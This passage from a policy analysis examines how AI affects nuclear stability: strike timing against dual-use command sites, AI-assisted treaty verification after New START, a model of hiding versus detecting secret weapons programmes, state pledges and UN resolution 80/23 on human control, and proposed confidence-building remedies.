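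Horowitz also concedes that his reply works less well where nuclear and conventional command systems are mixed, because a purely conventional war could then put nuclear forces at risk. In that case, faster strikes more directly reduce the time available to respond. Suppose a US campaign against China would mistakenly hit ten sites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the strikes are spread over 20 days, Beijing loses one site every two days and can ask Washington about each. If they all come on the first day, it loses one about every two and a half hours and may have to ask over damaged communications.

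Commanders could restore some of that time without slowing the rest of the campaign by requiring a senior officer with access to nuclear intelligence to approve any strike on a command post, warning radar or dual-use missile unit. In the Iran campaign, that rule would have covered well over 2,000 targets, far too many for a few officers to examine properly in 38 days. Specialists would therefore have to review the likely sites before a war, and someone would have to make sure their notes reached the targeting database.

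## Effects on arms control, proliferation and human control of nuclear weapons

Governments can reduce some of these dangers before a war by agreeing to limit their weapons and how they use them. These agreements also depend on intelligence, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has little reason to comply itself.

### How monitoring supports a treaty

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged lists of these weapons and their locations, reported changes, inspected each other's bases and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. The lists made the satellites far more useful because they told analysts where to look. If a country declared 18 launchers at a base, analysts could check that base instead of searching the whole country.

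AI can do much of the work of checking compliance with nuclear agreements, and monitors already use it for some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear explosions. The analysis combines data on ground vibrations, sound in the air and sea, and traces of radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring.

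Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, mainly by helping leaders understand a crisis better. Williams had already reasoned in *Remaining relevant* (2020) that if programs sorted the mass of intelligence and predicted how an adversary would respond, leaders would misread the adversary less often and have more time to decide. In *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024), she adds that better satellites help outside analysts monitor and verify what states do.

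The same reasoning applies to treaties. A government that can see that its rival is not building more missiles has less reason to build more itself, and a government that detects cheating early has time to respond without panic.

The argument that AI could prevent close calls is strongest where both sides fear the same mistake, such as taking an exercise for an attack. It is weaker where one side fears what the other could do with better intelligence. Favaro, citing Cox and Williams, lists "early warning, detection, and target identification" among the uses of AI that could prevent close calls. A Chinese missile officer would probably welcome better American early warning but fear better American target identification, which could help the United States strike China's missiles.

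### Counting launchers without helping to target them

Sensors that can count mobile launchers for a treaty can also help an attacker find them, but verifying a treaty requires much less of those sensors than a first strike does. Suppose a treaty allows 300 mobile launchers and a state secretly builds 30 more. If monitors have an independent 10 per cent chance each year of spotting each extra launcher somewhere it should not be, they have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one within a year. An attacker who could find one launcher in ten at a given moment would miss about 297 of the 330.

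Monitors can also wait a week for a clear picture, whereas an attacker needs a target's position from minutes ago. The 1991 START treaty took advantage of this. It let each side ask the other to bring mobile launchers into the open at their bases so that satellites could count them, after which the launchers could leave.

That compromise worked because satellites took pictures only occasionally. If several hundred radar satellites watched a country almost continuously, the same data would serve both purposes. Neither side could check the other's promise to use the data only for counting, because the two uses would differ only in the software run inside the other's intelligence agencies. Inspections create another problem because every close-up photograph of a real launcher is also a labelled example for training a recognition program.

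A treaty could set up a shared monitoring system that released its images a day late. A mobile launcher travelling at 40 km/h could by then be 960 kilometres away by road, so each side could use the images to count launchers but not to target them. However, the delay would not apply to either side's own satellites, which would still send images immediately.

AI monitoring therefore looks most useful for things that do not rely on hiding, such as silos, nuclear tests and the construction of new bases. States that depend on hiding have the most reason to refuse closer monitoring. China, which long relied on attackers doubting that they could find every missile, would give up more by accepting it than the United States, which has no mobile land-based missiles.

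Monitoring is also vulnerable to the kinds of deception described earlier. Favaro notes that blinding or deceiving a satellite can make it harder to detect an attack and to enforce an arms treaty. A state could use a forged image to accuse a rival of cheating or to excuse its own withdrawal. Inspectors on the ground are a good defence against such forgeries because they can check the site in person.

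### What has followed New START

When New START expired in February 2026, much of its monitoring had already stopped. On-site inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry removed the last legal limits on the two largest arsenals.

The Trump administration promised a "new era" of nuclear arms control involving more countries. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September editorial in the Arms Control Association's magazine, Kimball (2026) complained that the administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China. Kimball writes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons and fielding smaller ones for regional wars.

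Better satellite analysis cannot fully replace the treaty. A program can count silos, but a silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or several. American estimates of Russian warheads could therefore become less certain even as satellite images improve. Planners who are unsure of the number tend to prepare for the worst case.

AI itself would also be hard to cover in a new treaty. Williams points out that arms control has historically relied on counting weapons, and digital capabilities are harder to count. Britain, the United States and others have instead promoted rules for behaviour. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and 154 states later supported a UN resolution on the subject. Other countries can track the debris from such a test, but they would see nothing comparable if a state trained a program to find mobile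 launchers.

### A model of hiding and detecting weapons programmes

AI could also affect whether more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. Language models may replace some of the specialists a weapons programme needs, and 3D printing may produce parts that export controls would otherwise block. But heat-sensing satellites, trade records and AI that combines their data may expose a hidden plant.

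They score each side and subtract the detection score from the hiding score. Today's scores are 50 for detection and 20 for hiding. The hiding score follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off near 120. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved their monitoring after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If A is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a secret programme is

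0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4A))

If the detection and hiding scores are equal, the chance of detection is 55 per cent. It rises to about 98 per cent if detection is ten points ahead and falls to about 12 per cent if hiding is ten points ahead. The first term sets a minimum chance, because a defector or a lucky photograph might expose even a well-hidden programme.

Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret nuclear programme in any year, or about one attempt every 20 years in total. In a second version, the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection, because more states are tempted to try. Allison and Herzog compare ordinary improvements in detection with a "moonshot" of three large improvements within six years. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten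 years.

| AI scenario | Hiding score's initial doubling time | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is slow or moderate. If progress is very fast, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, upgrading detection two years sooner reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

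Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking and not as a forecast, which is wise because its results follow closely from its assumptions. The moonshot raises detection to 82 points, but hiding can approach 120, so hiding eventually overtakes detection in every scenario. In the limited scenario, this happens about four months after the model's ten-year period ends, so a 12-year version would look much less reassuring. In the transformative scenario, the moonshot delays this point by only about four months.

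The starting point also favours the monitors. With detection 30 points ahead, the formula implies that discovery is almost certain today, yet Iraq kept much of a large programme hidden until 1991. The paper checks its rate of attempts against a count of programmes that monitors discovered, which excludes any that stayed secret.

There is also a problem with the advice to raise the floor, or minimum chance of detection, for example by sampling the air for radioactive traces over wider areas. Allison and Herzog say in one place that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, when hiding is far ahead of detection, this cuts the share of programmes that escape from 90 to 85 per cent, which lowers the risk by only about 6 per cent.

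The larger doubt is whether progress in AI will help states make bombs. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have with complex hardware. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is sold everywhere and many countries already have people who can use it. Their reply is fair for design work, where today's models can help a great deal, but less convincing for producing enriched uranium and plutonium, which still takes large plants, special materials and time.

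### Whether detection deters programmes or invites attack

A state that wants the option of a bomb can build up civilian nuclear skills legally, pursue weapons in secret, or race for them openly. Allison and Herzog, drawing on the political scientist Vipin Narang, call these hedging, hiding and sprinting. Better detection should push states from hiding towards hedging. But a state already hiding a programme might respond to a sudden improvement in detection by pausing, giving up or sprinting before anyone can stop it.

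The model leaves out how other countries respond when they discover a nuclear programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Better detection could therefore mean fewer secret programmes but more attacks on those that remain. Suppose ten states would start secret programmes and monitors would detect half of them, giving rivals five possible targets. If AI raised the detection rate to 90 per cent, the number of targets would fall only if the higher rate deterred more than 44 per cent of those states from starting.

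Detection does not lead straight to an attack, however. Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water facilities became public in 2002, more than 20 years before the 2025 bombing. How rivals respond depends on their relations with the state, whether they think diplomacy can work and whether they can destroy the site. Reliable monitoring may even delay an attack by showing that a state is not rushing to build a bomb.

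False accusations may be the greater danger. A state that is hedging looks much like one in the early stages of hiding a nuclear weapons programme, and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases will flag many innocent ones. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Governments would be wise to treat an AI finding as a reason to send inspectors, and to offer a state that admits them some assurance against attack. Allison and Herzog's results support offering that assurance, because their estimates are especially sensitive to how many more states are tempted to try to build nuclear weapons.

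### What governments have promised about human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23, quotes two of these promises. The table compares the scope of those two promises, the American promise of 2022 and the resolution.

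| Statement | What humans are to control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | How much a person must check |
| France and the United Kingdom | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | What counts as "control and involvement" |
| China and the United States, 16 November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, intelligence and the choice of options |
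| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | How states would put it into practice |

The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is the narrowest commitment. It rules out a machine deciding by itself to launch, but a program could still detect an attack, judge its size and draw up the president's options. The French and British promise is broader because the word "informing" seems to include intelligence, but an officer who glanced at a program's summary before passing it on might count as involved.

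Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also addresses risks that arise before a launch order, warning that AI could distort the information behind a decision and shorten the time available to make it.

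A committee of the General Assembly approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained, which means China abstained.

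Three of the opponents thus voted against a text that quotes their own promises. Their votes do not necessarily show support for letting machines launch missiles, because the resolution also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and asks states to publish more about their command systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general dislike of international rules on AI. On a companion resolution, the US delegation had warned of "centralized control over a critical technology".

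The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons also called for human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

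The Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced even less. Williams found that the draft final document of its 2022 review conference used the word "technology" 27 times, but only once about how new technologies affect nuclear risk or disarmament. That passage would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to study and reduce their vulnerabilities, but Russia blocked the document. The 2026 conference also ended without an agreed final document, so the treaty's members still have no such joint commitment.

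In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome that, according to Kimball, urged governments to work with AI developers and researchers to avoid reckless uses of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account.

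### Why a human decision may still rest on a machine's intelligence

Suppose a program wrongly reports an attack, and a president asks three advisers whether to believe it. If all three rely on summaries from the same program, they may all agree that the attack is real. The president could then order a launch based on the false report without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human would still have made the decision.

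The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is still worth having. If an AI program gave a leader a convincing false warning once in 100 years, and the leader had a 10 per cent chance of acting on it, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 1 in 1,000 a year, compared with 1 in 100 for a system that launched automatically. But if the leader's other sources repeated the program's mistake, the chance of acting on the warning might rise to 50 per cent, and human control would only halve the risk.

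How much protection a human provides depends on whether they have information that does not come from the AI system. A promise to keep a human in control would be more useful if it said what a leader must see before ordering a launch, such as a report from officers who have examined the raw sensor data themselves. A government's own inspectors could check that this rule was being followed, although rivals could not. Kimball similarly recommends independent audits of armed forces' safeguards and regular reports on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

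Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These could stop a program from sending an order, but a person could still believe a forged report.

### Which remedy fits which danger

Other proposals address dangers that promises of human control do not cover. The table lists each proposal, its main purpose, and whether a rival could tell if a state was complying.

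| Remedy | Main danger it addresses | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to attack NC3 | A blinded state fears a disarming strike | Not for hidden malware |
| Limits on tracking nuclear forces | A state fears that its hidden weapons are exposed | For some ships and satellites, but not for software |
| Independent warning channels | False alarms and forged warnings | Hardly, but they protect their owner anyway |
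| Data exchange | Worst-case guesses about a rival's forces | Yes, with satellites and inspections |
| Hotlines | A misunderstanding in a crisis | Yes, by using them |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | A malfunction looks like an attack | Often, where both sides can watch the vehicles |

Favaro proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty each promise not to target the others' NC3. Favaro considers this achievable and compares it with the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The pledge would go further than that statement because it would rule out particular military plans. American planners who want to limit damage by destroying an enemy's forces would probably resist it. In the wargame described earlier, nearly all the teams that planned counterforce campaigns also planned a cyberattack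 on nuclear command.

Many command systems also serve conventional forces, so each state would have to say which systems the pledge covered. A list would help officers keep those sites off their targets, but an attacker could also use it to choose where to aim. India and Pakistan have faced a similar problem since 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them. Kimball writes that India nevertheless attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the 2025 war. Favaro's proposal would not cover India, Pakistan or North Korea. North Korea has threatened to launch automatically, which makes an attack on its command system especially dangerous.

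Limits on tracking would most directly address states' fear that their nuclear forces could be found. States could agree to keep submarine-hunting ships out of certain waters, or to limit the number of radar satellites that watch missile bases. Such limits would benefit Russia and China most and require the largest concessions from the United States, which leads in undersea warfare. Violations would be hard to detect because submarines can follow one another in secret. Companies also sell satellite images to many customers, so limiting government satellites might achieve little.

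A state can build independent warning channels without anyone's agreement, which makes them the most practical remedy for compromised intelligence. Favaro suggests using several kinds of sensor in different orbits, but warns that more satellites also give an enemy more points to attack. Favaro also suggests that Britain track objects in orbit itself, perhaps with one radar in the Falkland Islands and another in northern Scotland. If a warning satellite failed in a crisis, such a system could help Britain determine whether debris or an enemy had hit it. Rivals have little reason to object, since they also benefit if a state is less likely to fire by mistake.

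Data exchange would restore part of what New START provided. States can share numbers and launch notices without giving the current positions of mobile launchers, which avoids most of the risk that the data would help an adversary target them. Williams notes that the United States, Britain and France have historically been more open about their arsenals than Russia and China, although Britain and France now publish less than they did. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

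Hotlines are cheap, and few governments oppose them in principle, but they work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Convincing voice forgeries make it more important that hotlines use codes to confirm who is speaking.

An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems would extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other. Favaro mentions the 1972 agreement as a possible model for new measures among the five nuclear-weapon states. Britain pressed for more discussion of new technologies at the five states' meeting in February 2020, and an American official raised the risks of military AI in 2023. Williams warns that not all five are ready to discuss such sensitive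 subjects. The group's talks stopped in 2018 after Russia's poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain.

The current US government might accept a narrow deal between navies more readily than a UN resolution, because the deal would not create a global body to govern AI. The governments would need to agree on how a crew signals that it has lost control of a drone, and how quickly its government must confirm this to the other side.
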